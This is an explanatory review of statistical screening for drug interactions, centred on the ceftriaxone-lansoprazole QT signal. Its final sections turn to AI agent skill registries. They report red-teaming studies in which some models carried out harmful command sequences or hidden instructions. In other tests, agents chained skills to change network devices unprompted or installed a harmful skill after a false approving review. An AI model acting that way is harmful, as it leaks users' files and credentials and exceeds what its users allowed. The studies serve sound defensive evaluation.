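Many of the highest-ranked signals were not interactions. Ten of the top 20 came from one series of 25 reports of strabismus, or misaligned eyes. Each report named the same five drugs, which make ten pairs. The reports were probably duplicates that fell just below the cut-off for removal.

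Three more of the top 20 linked cerivastatin and gemfibrozil to depression, heart block and neurological disorders. When Norén's team investigated, they found some 600 very similar reports that a law firm had sent to a drug company. The reports described different patients but had a common origin, so they were not independent evidence. They don't undermine the link with rhabdomyolysis. Even if all 600 named rhabdomyolysis and both drugs, removing them would leave it in 484 of the remaining 831 reports, or 58%, still about twice the expected share.

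Another signal linked celecoxib, a painkiller, and citalopram, an antidepressant, to "drug abuse". The original reports showed that patients had received one drug in place of the other because the brand names, Celebrex and Celexa, are similar. These mix-ups are a real hazard and worth finding, but the patients had not taken the two drugs together.

Other signals looked more like possible interactions. One linked two childhood vaccines to episodes in which infants become limp and unresponsive. Another, which barely passed the screen, involved the antipsychotic risperidone and the epilepsy drug valproic acid. Doctors had already discussed that combination in medical journals. Norén's team had not yet assessed any of the signals clinically, so the number of true interactions among the 14,927 is unknown.

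### Biases in the reports

Doctors and patients do not report most harms. If they underreport all harms at the same rate, the shares stay the same and only the counts fall. Suppose complete reporting would produce 60 cases against 21 expected, for a comfortable lower limit of 1.13. If one case in ten reaches the database, the counts fall to 6 and 2.1, and the limit drops to 0.17.

Norén's team showed that their estimate also holds if people report some drugs, or some harms, more readily than others. It fails if how readily people report depends on the particular pair of drugs, or on the particular combination of drug and harm.

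Reporting habits also vary greatly from place to place. *Cross-national disparities in drug interaction reporting and assessment between Switzerland and Austria* (Rainer, Martinez De la Torre et al., 2026) compares two countries with similar populations, health systems and medicines. From 2008 to early 2024, Switzerland filed 1,159 usable reports of drug interactions and Austria filed 340. In Switzerland, specialists in clinical pharmacology assess the reports, which may explain part of the gap. The Swiss total also ranged from 7 to 199 a year, so a change in the number of reports may not reflect a change in harm.

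Report databases don't record how many people take the drugs, so Ω uses reports of other harms as a substitute. But an interaction can increase those harms too. If a pair doubled every kind of harm, each harm's share of the reports would stay the same and Ω would produce no signal. Analysts can limit the comparison to harms that neither drug is likely to affect, but this requires expert judgement for each pair, so routine searches include all reported harms.

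Heavy reporting about other drugs can also hide a signal, an effect analysts call masking. Suppose 1,000 reports name both drugs, and ten of them name the harm. If the harm appears in 0.2% of reports naming only one of the drugs, for each drug, and in 0.1% of reports naming neither, the expected count is about 3 and the pair is a signal. A scandal about a third drug then raises the harm's share of reports naming neither drug to 1%. Although the reports on the pair are unchanged, the expected count rises to 10, Ω falls to zero, and the signal disappears.

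Illness can distort the results in either direction. Jung and Jung applied Ω to reports from South Korea and found a signal for high potassium with the combination of aspirin and polystyrene sulfonate. But doctors prescribe polystyrene sulfonate to lower potassium, so the high potassium probably came before the drug in many of these patients.

In the same data, Ω missed a known interaction between potassium chloride and spironolactone, a diuretic that makes the body retain potassium. High potassium appeared in 10.5% of reports listing spironolactone alone but only 5.4% of reports listing both drugs. Patients usually receive potassium chloride because their potassium is too low, which may have hidden the effect. Jung and Jung suggest another reason, that doctors avoid combinations they know to be harmful, so few cases occur.

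Some researchers try to guard against such errors by using several statistical models. *Assessing the risk of adverse drug events*, a study of breast cancer drugs, accepts a signal only if Ω and three other models all detect it. This removes signals that depend on one model's assumptions, but it cannot remove bias in the reports, which all four models share.

Publicity also affects the counts. In their 2019 review, Noguchi and colleagues describe some common patterns. Reports tend to rise during a drug's first two years on the market and then decline. They also increase after news of a harm, and may increase for related drugs too. A warning about a drug pair can therefore lead to an excess of reports, which then seems to confirm the warning.

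Finally, many reports omit some of the patient's medicines. If a report leaves out one drug of a pair, the case moves from the "both" group to a single-drug group, which lowers the observed count and can raise the expected share. If doctors had left nateglinide off two of the five hypoglycaemia reports, the lower limit would have dropped from 1.34 to 0.36. Dates are often missing too, so an analyst may not know whether a patient took two drugs together or one after the other.

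### Larger combinations and newer methods

Ω handles only two drugs at a time, and data quickly become sparse for larger combinations. The imaginary pharmacy with 1,500 drugs has about 561 million possible triples. If a database held 1.6 million reports that each named five drugs, each report would contain ten triples. The whole database could then cover at most 16 million triples, or about 3% of the possibilities, and most of those would appear in very few reports.

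Bangard, Svendsen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports*, propose a way to search for combinations of any size. They score each combination by how unlikely its number of harm reports would be by chance. If 100 reports list the combination and 50 of those also list the harm, the program calculates the probability that 100 reports drawn at random from the database would include at least 50 with that harm. The lower the probability, the higher the score, so 50 out of 100 scores higher than 5 out of 10, though the share is the same.

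The program can't score every combination, so it starts with a random set of them, copies the ones with high scores, and repeatedly swaps, adds or removes drugs. It can also replace a drug with its whole family, which pools reports on similar medicines.

Bangard's team applied this to 1.6 million US reports from 2013 to 2015, of which 536 named myopathy, or muscle disease. The search took less than eight hours on one server and found 682 combinations of one to six drugs. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 107 remained. All but 11 of the 150 highest-scoring combinations included a drug or drug family from a short list, most of which were already known to harm muscle. This suggests that the program works, but also that it mostly rediscovers the effects of single drugs, since a harmless drug scores highly if patients often take it with a harmful one.

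Bangard's team add a final step that uses a form of logistic regression to separate true interactions from such cases. This step brings back the multiplicative baseline, under which cerivastatin and gemfibrozil looked safer together than expected. A search for the most dangerous combinations could therefore find such a pair and then reject it. Users can replace the final step with an additive one, which would avoid this problem.

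The new score is not clearly better than Ω for pairs. In a simulated test, the two were about equally good at ranking harmful pairs above harmless ones. Ω never rose above zero in that test, even for the harmful pairs, so its usual threshold would have missed them all. This result is hard to reconcile with the 100% sensitivity in Jung and Jung's simulation. It may reflect how Bangard's team built their data or calculated Ω.

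Other recent work improves the search for harms from single drugs. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) describes methods that use the whole table of drugs and harms to set how much each estimate is shrunk, whereas Ω always adds a half. They can also allow for the table's many zeros, some of which are inevitable because, for example, a pill can't cause an injection-site reaction. They estimate how strong an association is and how uncertain that estimate is, which helps reviewers decide what to check first.

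*A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025) reports much higher sensitivity than existing methods when counts are small, which is where Ω is weakest. But it leaves drug interactions to future work. Researchers still use Ω for pairs, as in *Exploratory assessment of bleeding risk*, a 2026 study of cancer drugs taken with blood thinners.

Another proposal is to keep Ω and make better use of each report. *Drug-Drug Interactions Leading to Adverse Drug Reactions with Rivaroxaban* discusses combining a positive lower limit with other clues, such as whether the harm began at a plausible time and whether the patient recovered after stopping a drug. These details are sometimes only in the doctor's written account, and they are often missing because VigiBase accepts reports with empty fields.

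## Ceftriaxone and lansoprazole: from a statistical signal to further evidence

Few signals like the 14,927 from Norén's search get a thorough check. One exception is the signal for ceftriaxone, an injected antibiotic used in hospitals for pneumonia and other infections, and lansoprazole, a common medicine that reduces stomach acid. *Coupling Data Mining and Laboratory Experiments to Discover Drug Interactions* (Lorberbaum, Tatonetti and colleagues, 2016) found signs in US reports that the two together lengthen the QT interval, then found supporting evidence in hospital heart tracings and laboratory cells. Later studies linked the pair to cardiac arrest. The interaction is still unproven, mainly because hospital patients on lansoprazole tend to be sicker than those on similar drugs.

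### Why nobody suspected the pair

Neither drug was known for disturbing the heart's rhythm. Companies test new drugs on the hERG channel, which terfenadine blocked. But they test each drug alone, and ceftriaxone alone has no clear effect on the channel. NEJM Journal Watch notes that routine testing does not cover combinations of drugs that have no known link to the risk. The enzyme tests in M12 would not have detected the suspected interaction either, because it is pharmacodynamic.

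Doctors were also unlikely to notice the interaction. Many patients who receive ceftriaxone in hospital are old and seriously ill, so a sudden death would rarely lead anyone to suspect the combination of an antibiotic and a stomach medicine.

### An indirect search of the reports

The team had 1.8 million US reports from 2004 to early 2009. Few mentioned a long QT interval, which shows up only on an electrocardiogram, so the team searched for more common side effects that tend to occur with it. *Discovering new drug-drug interactions using data science*, a doctoral thesis (Lorberbaum, 2017), describes this method.

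The researchers trained a statistical model on 23 individual drugs known to cause torsades de pointes and 530 with no known link to it. The model selected the 13 side effects, out of 11,305 in the reports, that best separated the two groups. Reports of arrhythmia or rhabdomyolysis raised a drug's score, while reports of haemorrhage or heart attack lowered it. The researchers then used the same 13 side effects to score pairs of drugs.

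Some of the 13 have a plausible connection to the heart. Low potassium, for example, can cause both rhabdomyolysis and a long QT interval. But the list also includes suicide and agitation, probably because several of the 23 drugs treat psychiatric illness. To some extent, then, the model had learned to identify the patients who take these drugs.

When given one pair of drugs that included a known QT-lengthening drug and one that did not, the model scored the first pair higher about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model did better than Ω, but the test favoured it because Ω is designed to discount harm that one drug causes alone. The model also did better than Ω on a list of important interactions from a US veterans' hospital.

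The team then discarded every pair that contained any of 180 drugs known or suspected to affect the QT interval. It also removed pairs that scored highly even when the model used randomly chosen side effects. That left 889 pairs.

### From 889 pairs to eight

For the second check, the team used 1.6 million heart tracings from 382,221 patients at Columbia University's hospital in New York. For each pair, it compared patients who had received both drugs within seven days with patients who had only ever received one. Every patient needed a tracing within 36 days of taking the drugs. A pair passed if the QTc was clearly longer with both drugs than with either alone, after a strict correction for the number of pairs tested.

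| Stage | Pairs left | Why pairs dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Search of US reports | 889 | |
| Hospital patients had received both drugs | 638 | Nobody had received the other 251 pairs |
| QTc was longer with both drugs | 34 | 604 pairs showed no clear difference |
| Adjustment for other medicines | 8 | Other medicines could explain 26 results |
| Laboratory test | 1 | The team tested only its top candidate |

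Some of the 604 pairs that failed had too few patients to reveal a real effect, so they were not all false alarms. The 34 that passed included some false alarms, since about 24 passed when the team ran the same comparison on randomly chosen pairs. Selecting pairs by searching the reports had therefore raised the number that passed by only 42%.

Random pairs probably pass because patients on two drugs are often sicker than patients on one. The team did not say how many of the random pairs that passed would still have done so after adjustment for other medicines. If the proportion was the same as for the real candidates, 8 out of 34, between five and six random pairs would have reached the final list. Most of the eight real candidates could then be there by chance or because of illness.

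In one of the eight pairs, men who received octreotide, a hormone drug, with lactulose, a laxative, had a median corrected QT interval 30 milliseconds longer than men who received octreotide alone. But doctors use both drugs to treat complications of advanced liver disease, which can lengthen the QT interval by itself.

The team chose to test ceftriaxone and lansoprazole in the laboratory because many people take lansoprazole. US doctors wrote more than 2.6 million prescriptions for it in 2010, and people can also buy it over the counter.

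### The effect in the heart tracings

The hospital had electrocardiograms for 934 men and 1,414 women on both drugs. The median QTc was 12 milliseconds longer in men on both drugs than in men on either drug alone, and 9 milliseconds longer in women. A QTc of at least 500 milliseconds signals a serious risk of torsades. Among men, 19% of those on both drugs reached that level, compared with 14% of those on ceftriaxone alone. Among women, the figures were 16% and 11%.

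The size of the effect depends heavily on the method used to correct for heart rate. The QT interval shortens when the heart beats faster, so researchers convert it to the value expected at 60 beats a minute. The hospital used Bazett's formula, which divides the QT interval by the square root of the time between beats, in seconds, while Fridericia's formula divides by the cube root. For a QT interval of 350 milliseconds at 100 beats a minute, Bazett's formula gives 452 milliseconds and Fridericia's gives 415.

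Lorberbaum lists the results for four formulas:

| Formula | Extra QTc in men, milliseconds (95% confidence interval) | Extra QTc in women, milliseconds (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Bazett | 12 (7 to 15) | 9 (5.2 to 11.3) |
| Hodges | 8 (4 to 10) | 4 (0.5 to 5.8) |
| Fridericia | 5.5 (3 to 8.5) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| Framingham | 5 (1.5 to 7) | 1 (−2 to 3) |

Bazett's formula exaggerates the QTc when the heart beats fast, as it often does during an infection. The gap between the Bazett and Fridericia figures implies a typical heart rate of about 87 beats a minute for men on both drugs, 84 on ceftriaxone alone and 76 on lansoprazole alone, so faster heartbeats probably account for part of the 12-millisecond increase. By the other formulas, the increase in men is still 5 to 8 milliseconds. The FDA would look more closely at a single new drug that added 5 milliseconds, and one that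 added 10 would have difficulty winning approval.

The result for women is also weaker because, when the team screened every pairing of a drug from ceftriaxone's family with one from lansoprazole's, only this pair passed every check, and it did so only in men. Other medicines may explain the increase in women.

The team also compared tracings from before and after treatment in the 603 patients who had both. Their QTc rose by about 9 milliseconds on average. This comparison removes lasting differences between patients, but many probably fell ill between the two tracings, since they needed an antibiotic. The comparison also contradicts one of the main results. Black women on both drugs had a QTc 12 milliseconds longer than those on one drug, but in the before-and-after comparison their QTc fell by 8 milliseconds, a change that could be due to chance. The racial differences the team reported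 are therefore doubtful.

As a control, the team examined lansoprazole with cefuroxime, an antibiotic related to ceftriaxone. The reports contained no sign of an interaction, and the tracings showed no clear effect. But only 107 men had taken this pair, and their increase was 7 milliseconds, with a confidence interval from −4.5 to 17, so the data do not rule out an effect as large as ceftriaxone's.

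### Tests on the potassium channel

For the third check, the team measured the electric current through the hERG channel in cells that carry it. A drug that blocks the channel reduces this current.

| Lansoprazole (micromoles per litre) | Ceftriaxone (micromoles per litre) | Current remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 100 | no clear change |
| 10 | 0 | 87% |
| 1 | 100 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 63% |
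| 10 | 100 | 42% |

The drugs blocked the channel far more together than separately, and illness in the hospital patients cannot explain this difference. When the team entered these results into a computer model of a heart cell, the electrical signal lasted 9 milliseconds longer with the lower dose of lansoprazole and 50 milliseconds longer with the higher dose.

The concentrations tested make this result hard to apply to patients. Lansoprazole normally peaks at 1.9 to 3.9 micromoles per litre of blood, so the large effect occurred at more than twice the usual peak. Most lansoprazole in the blood is also bound to proteins, which leaves much less free to reach the channel, and the effect was small at 1 micromole per litre.

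The control experiment also has a gap, because the team tested cefuroxime only with the lower dose of lansoprazole, where even ceftriaxone had little effect. The experiments therefore don't show whether cefuroxime would also block the channel with the higher dose of lansoprazole. The team could not explain how ceftriaxone strengthens lansoprazole's effect. The two drugs might react with each other, help each other bind to the channel, or act through another protein.

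### Cardiac arrests and deaths in Ontario

*Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death* (Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) counted cardiac arrests and deaths, which the Columbia study had not, among 31,152 patients in 13 Ontario hospitals between 2015 and 2021. All received ceftriaxone and a proton pump inhibitor, the class of acid reducers that includes lansoprazole. The study compared patients on lansoprazole with patients on other drugs in the class, mostly pantoprazole.

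| Outcome in hospital | Lansoprazole (3,747 patients) | Other proton pump inhibitors (27,405 patients) | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular arrhythmia or cardiac arrest | 126 (3.4%) | 319 (1.2%) | 1.7 percentage points (1.1 to 2.3) |
| Death from any cause | 746 (19.9%) | 2,762 (10.1%) | 7.4 percentage points (6.1 to 8.8) |

If the combination caused the whole adjusted difference in the first row, one in every 59 patients who took lansoprazole instead of a similar drug would have an arrhythmia or cardiac arrest as a result. That would be a very large risk for a combination that doctors can avoid.

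But the two groups differed greatly before treatment. In the lansoprazole group, 9.3% had been in intensive care before taking the drugs, compared with 1.9% of the other group, and 11.2% had been admitted to hospital for aspiration, in which food or fluid enters the lungs, compared with 2.6%. The lansoprazole group was also more likely to come from long-term care homes. One possible reason for these differences is that lansoprazole is available as a tablet that dissolves in the mouth, which suits patients who have trouble swallowing.

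Bai's team weighted the patients so that the two groups matched on these factors and many others, including age, heart disease and blood test results on admission. The list did not include feeding tubes, or swallowing problems in patients admitted for other reasons. The team calculated that a missing factor could explain the whole result for arrests only if it was at least 3.7 times as common in the lansoprazole group and also multiplied the risk by at least 3.7, or had a similarly strong combination of effects. They thought this unlikely, but aspiration and earlier intensive care were both more than four times as common in the lansoprazole group, so a large imbalance in a related factor is possible.

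The large difference in deaths suggests that some confounding remains. The adjusted difference was 7.4 percentage points for deaths but 1.7 points for arrhythmias and arrests. Even if every additional arrhythmia or arrest was fatal, these events would account for less than a quarter of the additional deaths. Hospitals may have missed some fatal arrhythmias, particularly in patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, but Bai's team accepts that differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

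The records did not include heart tracings or the dates of the cardiac arrests. Only eight patients in the lansoprazole group had a recorded ventricular arrhythmia, while 118 had a cardiac arrest, which can have many causes besides a long QT interval. Patients on lansoprazole also stayed in hospital for a median of 12.6 days, compared with 7.0 days for the others, which left more time for an arrest to occur.

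Everyone in the study took ceftriaxone, so the study could not distinguish an interaction from the risk of lansoprazole alone, or from the frailty of patients who receive it. Comparing the same acid reducers in patients on a different antibiotic would help. If lansoprazole users had just as many extra cardiac arrests without ceftriaxone, the combination would not be the cause.

### Other patients, and the question in 2026

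The remaining patient evidence is more limited. Bai and colleagues cite a letter about a patient whose QTc rose by 58 milliseconds after doctors added lansoprazole to ceftriaxone. *Unexpected Sudden Deaths Following the Co-administration of Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* (Harada, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of a large Japanese hospital database that, like Bai's study, linked the two drugs to more arrhythmias and cardiac arrests.

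Harada's team also reviewed 146 sudden deaths over ten years at a Tokyo hospital and found three patients who had received both drugs in their last 24 hours. All three were on dialysis for kidney failure. Their first heart tracings after they collapsed showed no ventricular arrhythmia, but staff had not been monitoring their hearts beforehand and might have missed an earlier one. The team did not count the patients who took both drugs and survived, so the review cannot show whether three deaths were more than expected.

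*Real-world evaluation of ceftriaxone-related safety events* (2025) found that emergencies were about as rare after ceftriaxone as after similar antibiotics. But the patients in its ceftriaxone group who took a proton pump inhibitor took pantoprazole, so the study did not test ceftriaxone with lansoprazole.

The Columbia researchers hoped a clinical trial would confirm their finding, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Dangerous Drug Interactions Uncovered with Data Science*. A small trial like Honig's terfenadine study could measure the QT interval in volunteers on each drug alone and on both together. It would avoid the differences between patient groups that weaken the hospital studies, but it would not show how many patients die.

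The question was still open in 2026. None of these studies reports such a trial or a warning about the pair on either drug's label, and there is no clear evidence that regulators have added one. Bai and colleagues want other researchers to repeat their study, but for now they advise doctors to stop lansoprazole or switch to a similar drug when a patient needs ceftriaxone. *A Cautionary Tale of Combination Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* (2025), a commentary on children's medicine, suggests closer monitoring or another acid reducer, although it found no published case of the pair harming a child. This advice is reasonable even if the interaction turns out not to be real, because switching usually has little downside for the patient.

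### How many signals survive

Tatonetti's group had used a similar indirect search in 2011 to link the combination of the antidepressant paroxetine and the statin pravastatin to raised blood sugar. Patient records from three separate databases supported that signal. But Duke, Han and colleagues (2012) point out in *Literature Based Drug Interaction Prediction with Clinical Assessment Using Electronic Medical Records* that this approach provides little evidence about how an interaction works.

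Duke's team instead started with mechanisms, using published enzyme experiments to predict 13,197 interactions in which one drug slows the breakdown of another. Patients in its records had taken 3,670 of these pairs. Five pairs were linked to more muscle disease than the two drugs' separate risks would explain. For loratadine with simvastatin, the risk was 9.3%, while the separate risks added up to 5.5%.

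Even these five are uncertain. When Duke's team counted only each patient's first episode of muscle disease, the links weakened and none would have passed the original statistical threshold. Four of the five pairs included loratadine, so something about the patients who took that drug may explain the pattern.

A more recent project began with interactions already described in scientific journals. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Jeong, Chen and colleagues (2024) used language-processing software to search 160,321 articles and found 111 interactions linked to severe harm. They checked these against the records of more than 3.4 million patients and confirmed nine that were missing from DrugBank, a large database of known interactions.

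One of the nine associates the cancer drug ibrutinib and the heart drug amiodarone with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors often prescribe amiodarone to treat atrial fibrillation, so the illness may have come before the drug, unless the analysis excluded patients who already had it.

| Project | Starting point | Candidates | Passed the check in patient records |
|---|---|---|---|
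| Columbia | Side effects in US reports | 638 pairs that patients had taken | 8 (1.3%) |
| Duke and colleagues | Enzyme experiments | 3,670 pairs that patients had taken | 5 (0.14%) |
| Vanderbilt | Published articles | 111 interactions | at least 9 (8%) |

These rates are not directly comparable. Duke's team checked only for muscle damage, so it would have missed interactions that raise drug levels without causing that harm. Of the 196 predicted pairs that other researchers had already tested in people, 123 (63%) raised drug levels substantially, though those researchers may have chosen the pairs most likely to interact. Vanderbilt's figure is a minimum because it leaves out any confirmed interactions that DrugBank already listed.

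The Columbia project is the closest guide to what happens to signals from report databases. About one in 100 of its signals were supported by patient records, and some of those were probably false. At that rate, fewer than 200 of Norén's 14,927 signals would remain. This estimate is rough at best, since the rate comes from one hospital and one kind of harm, and a rare pair of drugs can lack support because too few patients have taken it. The share that would pass a laboratory test is unknown, because the Columbia project tested only one of its eight candidates.

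Confirmation can take less than three years or more than a decade. For terfenadine and ketoconazole, an experiment in volunteers appeared in 1993, less than three years after the first published case. For cerivastatin and gemfibrozil, four and a half years passed between Bayer's first reports and a published trial. Quetiapine, an antipsychotic, had been on sale for nearly ten years before reports of an interaction with the painkiller methadone led to an investigation, and the label changed three years later, according to Lorberbaum. The reports that suggested an interaction between ceftriaxone and lansoprazole had all arrived by early 2009. The Columbia study appeared in 2016 and the Ontario study in 2023, and neither settled the question.

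## Screening a public registry of AI agent skills for risky pairs

SkillReact, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, is the closest AI counterpart to enzyme screening. They labelled each skill, an installable add-on for an AI agent, with what it can do and then, without running any of the skills, predicted which pairs could be dangerous. The method flagged tens of thousands of pairs, and an audit suggested that thousands of these were a real risk. But in the one test that compared a pair with its separate skills, installing the pair did not make models more likely to do harm.

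The skills came from ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports 65,175 listings there in June, nearly twice as many as in March. That many skills form about 2.1 billion pairs.

ClawHub checks skills one at a time. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes three scanners that examine each skill: an antivirus service, a search for suspicious code and text, and a program that assesses the skill's instructions. An automated reviewer then combines the results into one verdict. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with human reviewers on a pool of 276 skills. They estimate that each scanner caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention. A skill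 that passes these checks may therefore still be dangerous by itself.

### Eight capabilities and ten forbidden combinations

SkillReact records which of eight things a skill can do: read files, write files, open outgoing network connections, accept incoming ones, read the computer's environment settings, start other programs, use credentials such as passwords, and look up system details.

Wang's team then listed ten combinations of capabilities that no skill should have. The most common is file reading with outgoing network access. Suppose one skill can read a user's expense records but cannot send them anywhere, and another can contact an online calendar but cannot read the records. An agent with both skills could send the records to a stranger, by mistake or because someone had tricked it.

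A skill passes alone if its capabilities do not complete any of the ten combinations. SkillReact flags a pair if both skills pass alone but their pooled capabilities complete at least one. Labelling each skill instead of each pair reduces the work, much as enzyme screening does. The team's 1,520 skills form 1,154,440 pairs, but labelling the skills takes only 12,160 yes-or-no answers, and each new skill adds eight more.

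Of the 1,520 skills, 869 (57%) failed on their own. The other 651 formed 211,575 pairs, of which SkillReact flagged 47,075 (22.25%). The last column of the table shows the results of an audit in which a person checked 20 examples of each combination.

| Feared outcome | Capabilities that complete it | Flagged pairs | Judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private files leave the computer | file reading, outgoing network | 33,708 | 2 of 20 |
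| Environment settings leave the computer | environment reading, outgoing network | 17,808 | 5 of 20 |
| Credentials leave the computer | credentials, outgoing network | 13,568 | 5 of 20 |
| Files and credentials both leave | credentials, file reading, outgoing network | 6,996 | 5 of 20 |
| System details leave the computer | system information, outgoing network | 2,968 | 3 of 20 |
| The agent gains powers it should not have | environment reading, starting programs | 1,176 | 9 of 20 |
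| An intruder can return later | file writing, starting programs | 1,022 | 5 of 20 |
| An unknown program arrives and runs | outgoing network, file writing, starting programs | 797 | 2 of 20 |
| An intruder reaches other computers | credentials, outgoing network, starting programs | 779 | 2 of 20 |
| An outsider controls the computer | incoming network, starting programs | 56 | 1 of 20 |

Many pairs complete several combinations, so they appear in several rows. The 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches, where a match is one pair completing one combination.

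The 22.25% rate mostly reflects how common file reading and outgoing network access are. A skill with both abilities fails when screened alone, so every file reader that passes lacks network access and forms a flagged pair with every passing skill that has it. For example, 159 file readers and 212 network skills would be enough to produce the 33,708 pairs in the first row. Removing the detector for outgoing network access lowered the rate by 92%.

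### How many of the flags are real

SkillReact detects capabilities by searching each skill's text and code for fixed patterns. This is quick and repeatable, but the phrase "no API keys needed" can count as a sign that a skill uses credentials. Wang's team had a language model relabel 50 of the skills. Its labels agreed moderately well with SkillReact's on outgoing network access, but barely better than chance on file reading.

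The audit was meant to correct for such errors. Two language models from different companies judged each of the 200 matches, and a human reviewer made the final decision. A match counted as real if both skills had the capabilities in question and the feared outcome was plausible.

The reviewer accepted 39 of the 200 examples as real. Weighting each combination by how often it occurred, the team estimated that 18.2% of all matches were real, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. File reading with network access affects this estimate most because it makes up 43% of all matches. The reviewer accepted only two of its 20 examples, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Checking more examples of this combination would improve the estimate's precision the most.

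The human check may have been less independent than it seems, because the reviewer saw both models' answers first. The reviewer upheld all 159 judgements on which the models agreed. The models may have been right, but the reviewer may also have relied on their answers. Wang's team says a second reviewer should repeat the check without seeing the answers.

The audit also covered only flagged pairs, so it gives no estimate of how many dangerous pairs SkillReact missed. A match counted as "real" if a reviewer found it plausible, although nobody had seen the pair do harm. The audit is therefore more like a pharmacologist's opinion of a predicted drug interaction than a trial in volunteers.

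### From matches to pairs

The 18.2% is a share of matches, but a user would want to know the share of pairs that are risky. To estimate this, Wang's team multiplied 22.25% by 18.2% and got 4.05%, or about 8,600 of the 211,575 pairs. The calculation assumes that when a pair has several matches, they are either all real or all false, and that real risks are no more common among pairs with many matches than among pairs with one.

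The estimate depends on both assumptions. On average, 100 flagged pairs would have 168 matches, about 31 of them real. If each real match belonged to a different pair, 31 of the 100 pairs would be risky. If each risky pair had three real matches, about ten would be. The team's estimate corresponds to 18 risky pairs per 100 flagged.

| How the real matches are spread | Risky pairs per 100 flagged | Share of all 211,575 pairs |
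|---|---|---|
| One to a pair | 31 | 6.8% |
| As Wang and colleagues assume | 18 | 4.05% |
| Three to a pair | 10 | 2.3% |

Some clustering is likely, because a pair that can leak both files and credentials automatically completes three of the ten combinations. The team acknowledges that the true share could therefore be below 4.05%. To find out, a reviewer would have to judge every match of each sampled pair.

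These figures all describe pairs that users could install, and Wang's team did not know which pairs users had installed. The team's crawler found 5,128 registry entries but retrieved only 1,520, mostly because of technical faults. If the missing skills differ in capabilities from the retrieved ones, the rates for the whole registry would also differ.

### Whether the combination causes the harm

Wang's team next gave models the text of real skills from flagged pairs and directly asked them to carry out a harmful sequence of steps. Each model had nine trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands for the whole sequence every time. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the first step in eight trials and refused once, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Six models from other companies, which could only reply in text, fully complied in anywhere from one to all nine trials.

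A model's behaviour also depended on how the team presented the task. In another test, which used short descriptions of capabilities in place of real skills, Sonnet made harmful attempts in 10 of 27 trials and Haiku in 4, the reverse of their order in the first test.

The most informative test kept the harmful request the same and changed only the installed skills. The six text-only models each answered three times in each condition:

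| Skills installed | Complied with the request |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the pair | 11 of 18 |
| Both skills | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |

Compliance was highest without skills, at 94%. Neither skill alone raised that rate, so the expected rate for the pair under Ω, the measure used to screen drug reports, is also 94%. The observed rate was 61%, so Ω would show no interaction. It is unclear why skills lowered compliance. The sample is small, with 18 answers in each row from only six models.

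The interaction may be missing because the request asked for the harm outright. A model willing to obey needs no skill to do so, so the test mainly measured which models were willing. Another possible explanation is that the agent already had the relevant capabilities. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that an installed skill can direct the agent but gains no privilege that the agent's session did not already have. If the agent can already read files and use the network, adding a file-reading skill to a network skill does not create the dangerous combination, but it does give the agent more instructions and more occasions to use it.

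These results don't show that the flagged pairs are safe. A more realistic danger is that an agent doing ordinary work passes private information from one skill to another without being asked. Wang's team tried some indirect requests and hidden instructions, and the hidden instructions produced no harmful attempts in 27 trials. But they did not compare pairs with single skills during ordinary tasks.

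### Harm that builds up along a path

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, came closer to that comparison in June 2026. Their benchmark, SCR-Bench, looks at paths, in which an agent uses one skill and carries the result into the next. It covers three ways for a path to go wrong:

- In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. For example, one skill might list the devices on a network and another change a device's settings.
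- In trust transfer, a skill that reviews software gives its approval, and the agent then installs something harmful.
- In authorization confusion, the agent mistakes advice or a finding for permission.

Xie's team defines the risk of a path as a product:

path risk = a × q

Here **a** is the probability that the agent uses the path during a task, and **q** is the probability that it then does harm. If an agent uses the path in 20% of tasks and does harm in half of those, the risk is 10%. An approving review could raise both numbers. If they rose to 40% and 75%, the risk would be 30%.

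Small risks can also add up over many paths. Because order matters, 32 skills form 992 two-step paths. If each path had a 0.01% risk of harm and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one harmful path would be 1 − 0.9999⁹⁹², or about 9%. Xie and colleagues offer this kind of calculation as a rough guide, since real failures are unlikely to be independent.

The experiments used simulated files, devices and approval systems. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent changed something or approved a risky request. The table gives averages across models.

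| Mechanism | Models | Comparison condition | Harmful outcomes | Combined condition | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | 9 | Only the skill that acts | 1.4% | Both skills, neutral request | 33.6% |
| Trust transfer | 5 | No approving review | 1.1% | Approving review first | 83.9% |
| Authorization confusion | 10 | Unrelated context | 15.7% | Strong advice from another skill | 34.0% |

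The contrast for capability flow is large, but part of it follows from the scoring. A trial counted only if one skill found a target and the other changed that same target. The first skill can look but not act, so the rate with that skill alone was almost certain to be zero, and it was. The test does show that many agents will complete such a path without being told to, though the models differed widely. DeepSeek-V4 did so in 91.5% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Even when the request spelled out both steps, Opus did so in only 0.7% of trials, so it had probably declined to act rather than failed to see the connection.

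The trust transfer result is the most convincing of the three, because the agent faced the same kind of installation request with and without the review. With the review, four of the five models went from almost never installing the harmful skill to installing it at least 96% of the time. This shows how much damage a wrong safety check can do when an agent trusts it. However, it is not strictly a case of safe parts becoming dangerous together, because the skill was harmful by itself and an accurate check would have stopped it.

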